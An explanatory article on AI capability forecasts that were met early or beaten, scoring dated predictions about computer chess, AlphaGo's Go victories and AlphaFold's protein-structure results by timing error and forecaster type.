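# AI industry capability predictions that were met early or beaten

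## What counts as a forecast that was met early or beaten?

AI forecasts predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and the most visible ones now come from executives and scientists at the companies that build the systems. Some forecasts came true, and some events happened years earlier than people in the industry had predicted, though people remember the failures best. The cases with the fullest records concern the board game Go, protein structure, olympiad mathematics, exams for language models, the price of using those models, and coding.

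A *dated forecast* is a public statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that AI will reach a stated ability or level by a stated time. An *industry forecaster* is a person who led or did research at a company building AI when making the forecast. An *outside forecaster* is an academic, a survey respondent or a professional forecaster with no such position. The label depends on the forecaster's employer, so a professor who writes AI programs is still an outside forecaster.

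Every dated forecast needs a *resolution criterion*, the observable result that decides whether it came true. "A computer will win a match against the reigning world champion" has one, unlike "Computers will master chess", although people in the 1990s still disputed a lot about even the more specific wording.

Once the event has happened, the *timing error* is a subtraction:

timing error = actual date − forecast date

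The number is positive if the event came late, meaning the forecaster was too optimistic, and negative if it came early, meaning the forecaster was too cautious. A *beaten forecast* is one whose event came before the forecast date. The term also covers forecasts of performance levels. If a researcher expects a system to score 50% on a test by June and it scores 70% that June, the result beats the forecast even though there are no dates to subtract.

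Forecasts come in different forms, which makes small timing errors hard to interpret. "In 1997" is an estimate, "within ten years" is a deadline, and "more than 20 years" is only a lower bound. If someone says "within ten years" and the event happens in year four, the forecast was right and the forecaster may have expected year four, so a timing error of −6 years overstates that person's caution.

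Two more terms apply to groups of forecasts. The *hit rate* is the share of resolved forecasts that came true by their date. *Optimism bias* is a consistent tendency to forecast events sooner than they happen. Establishing this bias takes many forecasts, because a single one, however far off, can't show a consistent tendency.

### Whose forecast did the event beat?

When an AI system does something sooner than expected, news reports tend to merge three situations:

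- Someone in the industry had named a date, and the event came sooner. The industry was too cautious.
- Someone in the industry had named roughly the right date, while outsiders expected the event much later. The industry was accurate.
- Outsiders expected the event much later, and nobody in the industry had named a date. The outsiders were too cautious, and the industry has no forecast to score.

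Garry Kasparov's 1988 forecast about computer chess is a good example of an outsider's mistake. At a press conference in Paris that January, someone asked Kasparov, then world chess champion, whether a computer would be able to defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way," according to a Scientific American article (1990) by the builders of the chess machine Deep Thought. Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, California, so Kasparov was off by more than eleven years. His error would be relevant to judging the forecasts of people who built chess machines only if one of them had also predicted when a computer would defeat a grandmaster.

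### The world chess championship

IBM's purpose-built chess machine, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. The result settled forecasts made over the previous forty years, three of which come up often. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess in 10 years, as Deep Blue's designer Feng-hsiung Hsu recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, says he predicted 1997. Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, predicted 2011.

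- Simon: 1997 − 1967 = +30 years
- Levy: 1997 − 1997 = 0
- Thompson: 1997 − 2011 = −14 years

The median is 0, and the hit rate is two out of three, since a computer had won by 1997 and therefore also by 2011. The mean is a little over +5 years, which on its own would make these forecasters look optimistic.

A forecaster's job matters as much as the forecast's date. Simon was a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, so his forecast, which missed by thirty years and is perhaps the best-known miss in the field, does not count against the industry. Thompson and Levy both qualify as industry forecasters. Thompson worked at Bell Laboratories, where he and Joe Condon designed and built the chess machine Belle in 1977, according to Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Thompson* (2005). Levy was running a company called Intelligent Software, which programmed many chess computers,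 according to *Chess on Chips*, a home-computing article from the mid-1980s.

That would leave 0 and −14 on the industry's side. Both numbers are based on what the two men said long afterwards, and the earlier record does not quite match either figure.

Levy claimed in *The Games Computers Play*, an early 2016 HuffPost column, that an old article of his had given 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion. The article, *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), appeared in a computer-chess journal eleven years before the match. But *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a thread on the newsgroup rec.games.chess, includes a summary of a 1991 book by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn. According to the summary, Levy in 1986 extended the trend in chess programs' performance ratings from 1967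 to 1985 and arrived at world-champion level in 1994, not 1997.

The summary is second-hand, but it dates from four years before the match, when nobody could have adjusted the figure to fit the result. It therefore deserves more weight than a recollection from 2016, and its figure gives Levy a timing error of +3. The two dates may still be compatible, because Levy may have expected a computer to reach the champion's rating three years before it could beat him in a match.

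In June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, Thompson recalled a poll taken at a computer chess championship around 1980. He said he had answered 2011 and everyone else had been far too optimistic. The nearest thing to a contemporary record is Craig Stinson's 1982 report in the magazine *Softline*, which gives Thompson's answer as "more than 20 years". Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1981* lists that report under the 1981 North American championship, so the answer probably dates from then, which would put the event after 2001. Thompson was therefore too cautious by at least four years, while the fourteen-year figure depends on his memory.

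Levy and Newborn's book also includes a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, and the 1993 thread lists some of the answers.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Year given | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, academic | 1957 | 1967 | +30 |
| Ken Thompson, Bell Laboratories, in *Softline* | about 1981 | after 2001 | −4 or lower |
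| Ken Thompson, as he recalled in 2012 | about 1980 | 2011 | −14 |
| David Levy, chess-software company, in the 1993 summary | 1986 | 1994 | +3 |
| David Levy, as he recalled in 2016 | 1986 | 1997 | 0 |
| David Levy, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2014 | −17 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 1994 | +3 |
| Robert Hyatt, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2000 | −3 |
| Robert Hyatt, academic, on the newsgroup | 1993 | 2010–2020 | −13 to −23 |
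| Median of the Edmonton survey | 1989 | about 2000 | about −3 |

Simon, Levy and Thompson became the standard examples because their dates make a good story. This is a *selection effect*, since the forecasts people remember differ from the full set that people made. The survey's averages suffer less from this. Its median was about 2000 and its mean 2005, so eight years before the event, people who followed computer chess closely tended to expect it later than it happened. The mean understates their caution, because it leaves out anyone who, like David Cahlander, answered "never". In 1984, experts on a panel at a computing conference were still split over whether the best human player would ever lose to a machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

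The table also shows a weakness of the hit rate. Levy's forecast of 2014 counts as a hit because a computer had won by then, while Hsu's forecast of 1994 counts as a miss, although it was only three years off and Hsu went on to build the winning machine. Anyone can get a perfect hit rate by naming distant dates, so the size and sign of the timing error must be reported with it.

### A game, a match or a title

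All these figures assume that the event was a won match, but some forecasters had not settled that point. In the 1993 thread, Don Wedding asked what "defeat" meant and gave a date for each meaning, 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 and won a match against him in May 1997, so Wedding was right about the game and 23 years too cautious about the match. Another poster, Paul Rubin, also guessed 1996 for a game but answered "never" for a match, because he thought no champion would agree to play one once the machines had started winning. He had a point about criteria in general, since some can be met only if somebody chooses to stage the test.

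An earlier bet had the same ambiguity. In 1968, at a party in Edinburgh, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 against it, more than half his annual salary, and other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that nobody wrote the terms down. In 1978 he won the deciding match against the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, but he lost the fourth game after choosing a risky opening. McCarthy and two of the other backers paid. If the bet had been about a single game, they would have had a case for keeping their money. Levy did not lose a match to a computer until Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, which makes McCarthy's timing error +11 years.

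After Deep Blue's win, the argument shifted to the title. Crocker (1997), in a mailing-list reply about Simon's old forecast, argued that the machine had not yet fulfilled it, because IBM had tuned Deep Blue to play Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds that a human challenger has to win. By that criterion, Simon's timing error was still growing. The strictest reading requires a computer to hold the official title, but Phelps and Whitley noted that the world chess federation did not award titles to computers, so a forecast judged that way could not have come true at any level of play.

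### Targets, trends and hints

Many statements that sound like forecasts don't meet the definition. A target, for example, expresses an intention. In 1989, IBM took up the challenge of beating the world chess champion, and a team can hold such a goal while privately giving itself a one in five chance of reaching it by a given year. Missing the goal is a forecasting error only if someone on the team also said they expected to reach it by then.

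A description of a past trend is not a forecast either. Levy's ratings for 1967 to 1985 recorded what programs had already done, and he made a forecast only when he extended the line past 1985. An executive who observes that a price has fallen tenfold each year has not predicted next year's price, even if the audience takes the remark as a promise.

Hints from people who already know the result are harder to spot. Suppose a laboratory has already seen its machine beat a champion in private, and its director then tells a reporter that a breakthrough may be only months away. The remark will later look like a good forecast, but it shouldn't count as one because the director already knew the outcome. Levy's prediction that he would lose 4–0 to Deep Thought was a real forecast by comparison, because he knew his opponent was stronger but had not yet played a game of the match.

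Some statements lack a date. In an *Omni* interview, reposted by the blog Afflictor as *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy expected a computer world champion "in due course". He was right, but his prediction can't be scored because he gave no year to check it against.

### Right about the date, wrong about the method

A forecast usually comes with a reason as well as a date, and either can be wrong without the other. Losing his bet did not trouble McCarthy, but he wrote to Levy that he had expected an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force, which examines as many positions as possible instead of judging a few of them well.

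Hyatt got the date wrong, but his reason had some merit. He had written Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer chess champion, and in 1993 he postponed his forecast from 2000 to the 2010s because programs still could not judge an isolated passed pawn. Such a pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend, wins some games and loses others, and programs could not search far enough ahead to tell which. Hyatt concluded that search was nearly good enough and that a lack of chess knowledge was holding the machines back.

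Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, partly support Hyatt. Deep Blue doubled in speed between its two matches with Kasparov. They estimate that it effectively had to consider four or five moves at each turn, so the doubling let it search about log 2 ÷ log 4.5, or a little under half a ply, deeper (a ply is one move by one player). Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play, and the commentary attributes most of the improvement to added chess knowledge. Hsu gives search more of the credit but grants that better evaluation of positions helped. If the commentary is right, Hyatt correctly identified what the program lacked but was wrong to think that adding it would take decades.

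Hsu later made the opposite kind of error, getting the date right but the method wrong. In 2007 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that brute force could produce a world-champion-level Go machine within 10 years. The machine came on time, but it relied on deep learning, in which a program learns to judge positions from millions of examples. His forecast was met if only the date counts, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than one that was right for the right reason. His argument rested on faster chips and deeper search, and it could have produced a wrong forecast for a problem that deep learning did not help solve.

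## Did computers win at Go a decade ahead of forecast?

Hsu's 2007 forecast about Go came true on time, yet Go is the usual example of AI arriving ten years early. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional player without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) announced the result in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* and wrote that people had thought it at least a decade away. In *AlphaGo*, a blog post from the same week, Silver and Hassabis (2016) credited that estimate to experts. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) applied the decade instead to the defeat of a world champion, which came five months after AlphaGo beat the professional.

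The evidence for the original claim is thin. Silver and colleagues support it with three citations: a survey of game-playing programs from 2000, an article on computer Go from 2002 and a Wired article from 2014. If the 2000 and 2002 pieces put a computer win at least a decade away, they were right, because it came 15 and 13 years later. Only the Wired article, which reported a forecast by the Go programmer Rémi Coulom, was recent enough to make a win in October 2015 look early.

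### Why Go was hard and how AlphaGo played it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A game with about b legal moves per turn that lasts about d turns has roughly b^d possible sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues put b at 35 and d at 80 for chess, which gives about 10^123 sequences. For Go, they use 250 and 150, which gives about 10^360.

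Neither chess nor Go programs can search to the end of the game. Chess programs stop after some number of moves and score the position, mostly by counting pieces. In *Go-bot, Go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto considered the lack of such a score in Go a bigger problem than the number of moves. A single stone is worth little, and the value of a position depends on which groups of stones will survive. Hsu estimated in IEEE Spectrum that a program might have to search between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions to determine whether one group would survive, and that a typical game could have more than ten such groups at once, each affecting its neighbours.

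From around 2005, programmers got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays random moves to the end of the game many times and counts the wins. If random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better. The program then runs more simulations of the moves that are doing well. By 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional who gave it a handicap of four free stones at the start, and Schaeffer and colleagues rated it a very strong amateur. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually", which is too vague to score.

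AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to win more often. Without search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

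The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program played against itself. The two errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

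During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it chose the move a that maximised

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore began with moves a strong human might play, and the bonus u shrank as a move collected visits. When a simulation reached a new position s, AlphaGo scored it as

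V(s) = (1 − λ)v(s) + λz

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast playout to the end of the game. An equal mix, λ = 0.5, worked best. AlphaGo updated the averages along the path and, when its time ran out, played the move with the most visits. The policy network reduced the number of moves it had to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look.

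AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match in London on 5–9 October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, it beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the past decade, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, 3–0 (Allen, 2017, *Demis Hassabis*, conference abstract).

### The dated forecasts

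Most forecasters had world-champion level in mind, so the table measures their errors from the match against Lee. It measures Coulom's error from the match against Fan, because Silver and colleagues cite his forecast as a prediction of when a program would beat a professional.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What the forecaster expected | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy, chess-software entrepreneur | after 1994 | World-champion level about 2035 | −19 |
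| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Microsoft Research | October 2007 | World-champion level within 10 years | −1.6 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, programmer | 2011 | Superhuman level in 4 years | +1 |
| Turing centenary audience | June 2012 | From under 10 years to 90 or more | no single figure |
| Rémi Coulom, designer of Crazy Stone | May 2014 | Win against a professional in about 10 years | −8.6 |
| Michael Bowling, academic | 2015 | Superhuman level in at most 5 years | about −4 |
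| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | 19 February 2015 | Go "solved" by about 2016 | 0 |

The later match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, is a defensible alternative. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) also dates superhuman play to 2017. Using the Ke Jie match would add a little over a year to every figure except Coulom's. Hsu would still have met his deadline, with five months to spare, but Yamashita would have been too optimistic by about two years and Hassabis by about one.

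Hsu gave a deadline, and so did Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a form of poker, so their negative errors are not a sign of caution.

Levy's error is the largest in the table, and he explained it in HuffPost a month before the Lee match. Strong Go players often can't say why a move is good, except that it gives the stones better "shape". Levy reasoned that programmers would make slow progress because they could not get this knowledge from experts. But AlphaGo learned from the moves experts had played, so it did not need their explanations. Levy also admitted that he had not accounted for Hassabis taking up the problem.

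The poll at the 2012 Turing centenary is the closest thing to a survey of experts, but it is a poor one. After Ken Thompson told a story about overoptimistic chess forecasts, a questioner asked for a show of hands on when computers would win at Go, starting with distant dates and coming down ten years at a time. He seems to have meant "within 90 years", "within 80 years" and so on, so nobody should have raised a hand for the first time at a lower number. But new hands went up at 50 years, so some people must have understood him to mean "about 50 years from now". The ambiguity matters most at ten years, when a fair number of people raised their hands. They were right if they meant "within ten years", but six years too cautious if they meant "about ten years".

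When the questioner reached "less than ten years", only one man still had his hand up, and the room laughed at him. He was right. Others may have agreed with him, since many people never raised a hand and Thompson's story had just warned everybody against optimism. The audience as a whole was probably too pessimistic, but nobody can calculate a median forecast from the recording.

The two forecasters who calculated a date got very different answers. Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs up to 2011 and found that they would pass the best humans in four years. *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn's message to a computer-Go mailing list, gave 32 years for a win against any professional, although his intuition was that ten was reasonable. Programmers had only begun to apply Monte Carlo methods to Go around 2005, so his 32 years would have lasted until at least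 about 2037, and his calculation was more than twenty years too cautious.

The forecasts differed because Hearn assumed that the Monte Carlo technique would not improve, while Yamashita's line followed the actual strength of programs, which already included the effect of better algorithms. Hearn thought that improvements to the technique might shorten the wait by a decade. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites earlier research which found that model-based forecasts about AI generally do better than intuitive ones. Yamashita's forecast fits that finding, but Hearn's intuition was much more accurate than his model.

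### What Hassabis said and what he knew

The most accurate forecast in the table rests on a single post in a Go forum. In *Go and AI*, Matthews (2015) described a talk that Hassabis had given in Cambridge the evening before, and reported an announcement that Go would be a solved problem "in Artificial Intelligence terms" by about 2016. Charles Matthews had taught Hassabis Go when Hassabis was an undergraduate.

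Matthews wrote the post eight months before the Fan Hui match, so it is better evidence than Levy's and Thompson's recollections about chess. It is less clear what the forecast required. When other members asked what "solved" meant, Matthews answered that the wording was his own and that Hassabis must have meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. He added that the only clear prediction was of dramatic progress. The forecast came true in March 2016 if Matthews understood Hassabis correctly, and Hassabis was still right if he promised only dramatic progress, though that is a much easier test.

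Most of the other members were sceptical. One said that anyone who made such statements about 2016 did not know what he was talking about. Another offered to bet "a few grand" against the prediction. An identical profile suggests that the same member had written in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) that better-than-human play was maybe ten years off, or about 2021.

The forum's members had ample technical information. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported a neural network that won 86% of its games against the traditional program GNU Go without any search. DeepMind researchers had also published a network that predicted expert moves, and the forum discussed its weaknesses in detail. One member described the next step, letting such a network choose the candidate moves for a Monte Carlo tree search. He thought this might produce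 a program of professional strength, though he called it a leap of faith.

Hassabis had information that the forum lacked. Matthews reported that DeepMind already had a program of about his own strength, 3 dan, a solid amateur rank but far below professional level. Hassabis could see how fast it was improving. He also knew that his company intended to keep working on it and could decide how many people and computers to use. Outsiders had to guess all this, and Levy's admission shows how much a wrong guess could matter. Hassabis's statement was therefore partly a plan, but it was still a prediction, because no program had yet beaten a professional and DeepMind's might have stopped improving.

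Expertise in the field did not give others the same advantage. Coulom knew Monte Carlo Go as well as anybody and had written one of the world's strongest programs, yet his forecast was off by more than eight years. Knowing how the best existing program worked helped little in predicting one that judged positions differently.

A second comparison comes from the weeks before the Lee match, when AlphaGo's win over Fan was already public. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the researchers behind *Go-bot, Go*, and David Fotland, an Amazon engineer who had written his own Go program, both still expected Lee to win. They could judge AlphaGo only by its October games, while DeepMind could play its current version against the October one. Brundage (2016), a researcher at Arizona State University, took Hassabis's apparent confidence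 as a sign that the program had improved in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match. He also extended the relationship between computing power and playing strength in DeepMind's data and found that longer thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo close to Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won four of the five games.

Another remark by Hassabis about Go does not count as a forecast, because he made it twelve days after AlphaGo completed its 5–0 win over Fan. On 21 October 2015 the game designer Dario De Toffoli suggested in an interview with Hassabis that there might be a surprise about Go. Hassabis agreed that in a few months there would be "quite a big surprise", according to Studiogiochi's *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli* (2015). The remark spread in November through reports such as the American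 Go Association's *Google's artificial intelligence whiz hints he's cracked go* (2015), which attributes nearly the same exchange to an interview with the Royal Society.

### Was the surprise overstated?

Brundage thought people had overstated how sudden AlphaGo's success was. He pointed out that nobody had systematically asked experts when a computer would win at Go, and that opinion was far from unanimous. Bowling had predicted it would take five years at most, and Brundage and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. At a gathering about a year earlier, specialists in game AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

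He is persuasive on this point, but a selection effect could weaken his own evidence too. The accounts of Bowling's and Yamashita's forecasts come from an essay he wrote after the Fan Hui result was public. In February 2016, people who had been optimistic about Go were more likely to be remembered than people who had expected to wait until 2030.

Brundage's second argument was that AlphaGo took an unusual amount of hardware and labour. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two worked on Facebook's Go program. The largest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs. The smallest AlphaGo, with one GPU, seemed only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone.

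The results in Silver and colleagues only partly support this. DeepMind measured the small versions at 2 seconds per move, but Crazy Stone's rating came from games at 5 seconds per move, so the comparison disadvantages AlphaGo. The standard single-machine version, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones. Each stone is worth roughly one amateur rank, so this result puts AlphaGo more than four ranks ahead.

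The version that played Fan had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, more than twenty times as many of each, and it beat the single-machine version in 77% of games. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into rating points, that is a gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.77 ÷ 0.23) ≈ 210 points

Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank. By that measure, AlphaGo on a single machine was already four or more ranks ahead of Crazy Stone, and spreading it across many machines added less than one. Hardware still mattered, because AlphaGo's networks needed GPUs and Crazy Stone used none. But extra GPUs alone would not have closed the gap, because Crazy Stone had no large neural networks to run on them.

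Brundage also argued that Go programs had been improving quickly before AlphaGo. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists the rank of the program Zen on a popular Go server as 1 dan in 2009 and 5 dan in 2012. At that pace, Zen would have reached 9 dan, the top amateur rank, in 2015. But progress slowed, and by January 2016 an experimental version had reached about 7 dan only briefly, reportedly with the help of neural networks. At two ranks in three or four years, Zen would have reached 9 dan in about 2019 or 2020, and the best professionals are stronger still. This rough extrapolation puts AlphaGo several years ahead of the trend, which fits Brundage's suggestion that it may have been "a few years ahead of schedule".

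Fotland, who had followed computer Go closely enough to write a program, told Scientific American that the leap in performance was "completely unexpected and unprecedented", which is hard to reconcile with mild surprise. He named no earlier date, so his surprise doesn't show how many years off he was, but Coulom's forecast does. Brundage's adjustments for staff and hardware help explain Coulom's error but don't reduce it, because Coulom had forecast when a computer would win, regardless of the effort behind it. The adjustments do make his surprise weaker evidence of a sudden leap in algorithms, since part of what he failed to foresee was Google's decision to spend so much on Go.

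### Whose forecasts were too cautious?

Hsu and Hassabis are the only people in the table who clearly qualify as industry forecasters, and neither was far off. AlphaGo met Hsu's deadline 19 months early, and Hassabis named the right year if Matthews understood him correctly. DeepMind describes its win as a decade early, but it had apparently expected to win at about that time.

The forecasts that AlphaGo beat by a wide margin came mainly from people outside such companies. Hearn was an academic at Dartmouth College, and a member of a Go forum guessed "maybe 10 years" in 2011. Some of the Turing centenary audience also belong in this group, though it is impossible to say how many.

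Coulom and Levy are harder to classify. Coulom's Crazy Stone was a commercial program, and Levy had run a chess-software company in the 1980s, but neither man was doing research at a large AI laboratory. If they count as industry forecasters, Go provides two cases of the industry being much too cautious, by 8.6 and 19 years; otherwise it provides none. Of all the dated forecasts, Coulom's comes closest to the ten years in the popular claim, and he made it about nine months before Hassabis spoke in Cambridge.

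## Was protein structure prediction solved sooner than its developers forecast?

On 13 March 2016, when AlphaGo had already won its match against Lee with one game left to play, a film crew recorded Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, and talking about what DeepMind should do next. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," he said, as Kahn reported in *Know when to fold ’em* (2020). Less than five years later, the organisers of the field's main contest announced that DeepMind had done it, and researchers described the result as astonishingly early. Hassabis does not seem to have forecast a year for solving the problem, though he had apparently named the right year for Go.

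### The folding problem and its contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene specifies their sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs, for example, work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence alone determines the shape, so a computer could in principle calculate the shape from the sequence. But it can't try every possible shape. The physicist Cyrus Levinthal worked out in the 1960s that a random search would take longer than the age of the universe, although a real protein folds in milliseconds.

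Laboratories can measure a protein's structure instead of predicting it, usually by crystallising the protein and firing X-rays at it. Kahn cites an estimate that this takes about 12 months and costs $120,000 per protein. By 2020 scientists knew of more than 200 million proteins but had measured the structures of fewer than 200,000.

In 1994 the biologist John Moult started the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a biennial contest. Experimenters give the organisers protein structures they have measured but not yet published. Contestants receive only the proteins' sequences and submit predicted structures, which the organisers compare with the measured ones. Contestants can't tune their programs to unpublished answers, so CASP is a much better way to judge whether a forecast came true than a company's own test.

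The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The organisers lay the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many amino acids are close to their correct positions:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi gives a rough guide to the scale in his essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score around 20, a roughly correct overall shape scores about 50, and scores above 90 require the small details to be right as well. Moult regards a score of 90 as equivalent to a laboratory measurement.

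### From CASP13 to CASP14

DeepMind first competed in 2018, at CASP13, with a program called AlphaFold. Like other programs of the time, it compared a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, the amino acids there are probably close to each other in the folded shape. Most earlier programs predicted only whether a pair touched. AlphaFold's neural network gave a probability P(d) for each possible distance d between the two, and the program then adjusted the chain to minimise a function whose main part was

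V = −Σ log [P(d) ÷ P_ref(d)]

The sum runs over all pairs, and P_ref(d) is a background probability for the same distance. The function is therefore low when the network gave the shape's distances higher probabilities than the background does.

AlphaFold had the best score on 25 of the contest's 43 hardest proteins, and the next team had the best on three. But AlphaFold matched laboratory accuracy on only about three of the contest's 104 targets.

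For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced the separate parts with a single network that predicted the final structure from the related sequences, so it could train every stage on the error in that structure. AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets and, according to Google DeepMind (2020), 87.0 on the hardest category. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70.

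Moult at first suspected that some of the answers had leaked. He asked Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, to test AlphaFold 2 on a protein whose structure Lupas had failed to work out for almost a decade. Lupas used the program's prediction as a guide and solved the structure from his old X-ray data in half an hour. The organisers' own account, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), describes the results as a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins.

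### Who had named a date?

No dated forecast by anyone at DeepMind from before CASP14 has come to light. In Seoul, Hassabis said what DeepMind could do, but not when. He wrote in 2026 that he had known after the match that the technology was ready for scientific problems. The recording supports this but gives no year. In an undated interview with the Academy of Achievement, he described structure prediction as a goal but gave no deadline. After CASP13, he told *The Guardian* in December 2018, "We've not solved the protein folding problem, this is just a first step," as Peng (2018) reported. Neither John Jumper, who took charge of the team after CASP13, nor Moult appears to have published a date.

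AlphaFold therefore doesn't count as a case of the industry beating its own forecast, though people often cite it as evidence that the industry underestimates itself. DeepMind may privately have expected to succeed in 2018, 2020 or 2030, which would make the 2020 result late, on time or early.

Statements of surprise made afterward can't substitute for a recorded forecast. The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Blopig, a blog by protein researchers, said that nobody had expected a solution so quickly. Neither identified anyone who had written down a predicted date.

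Some people at DeepMind were surprised too. On 21 November 2019 Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who prepared the team's test proteins, found that AlphaFold 2 had predicted the structures of many proteins in a new batch to within 1.5 ångströms. She assumed she had accidentally included proteins from the training data, and the team spent several days looking for a mistake, but there was none. Her reaction suggests that she expected worse results that day, but it does not show when she expected good ones.

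The clearest dated forecast came from an academic. In December 2018 AlQuraishi, who had entered his own program in CASP13, published *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, an essay in which he estimated that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. If that trend continued, he wrote, then "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years" the problem would be solved in terms of overall shape, which he defined as a mean GDT of about 85. Two contests later meant CASP15, at the end of 2022:

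timing error = 2020 − 2022 = −2 years

AlphaFold 2's median of 87.0 on the hardest proteins is close enough to a mean of 85 to count, though the measures are not quite the same. The forecast was heavily qualified. AlQuraishi saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas, and elsewhere in the essay he called something like a solution "conceivable within ~5 years". AlphaFold 2 met that deadline at CASP14 with three years to spare. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) also gave about four years to reach 85%. Since it used the same figures seven months later, it probably repeated his estimate and shouldn't count as a second forecast.

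When readers congratulated AlQuraishi for being right, he told them he had been wrong. He had expected programs to get the overall shape right by 2022, but he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. This would put his timing error at about −8 years. He never published that expectation, so it can't be scored, but his account is more believable than Levy's recollection about chess because it makes the forecaster look worse.

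His forecast seems to have been reasonable for everyone except DeepMind. He had expected the typical error in the position of a protein's backbone to fall to 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 he judged the second-best team to be about on course for that. AlphaFold 2 had already reached 1.6 ångströms. No one can check how the other teams would have done by 2022 on their own, because by then they had adopted DeepMind's program. The most successful methods at CASP15 incorporated AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*.

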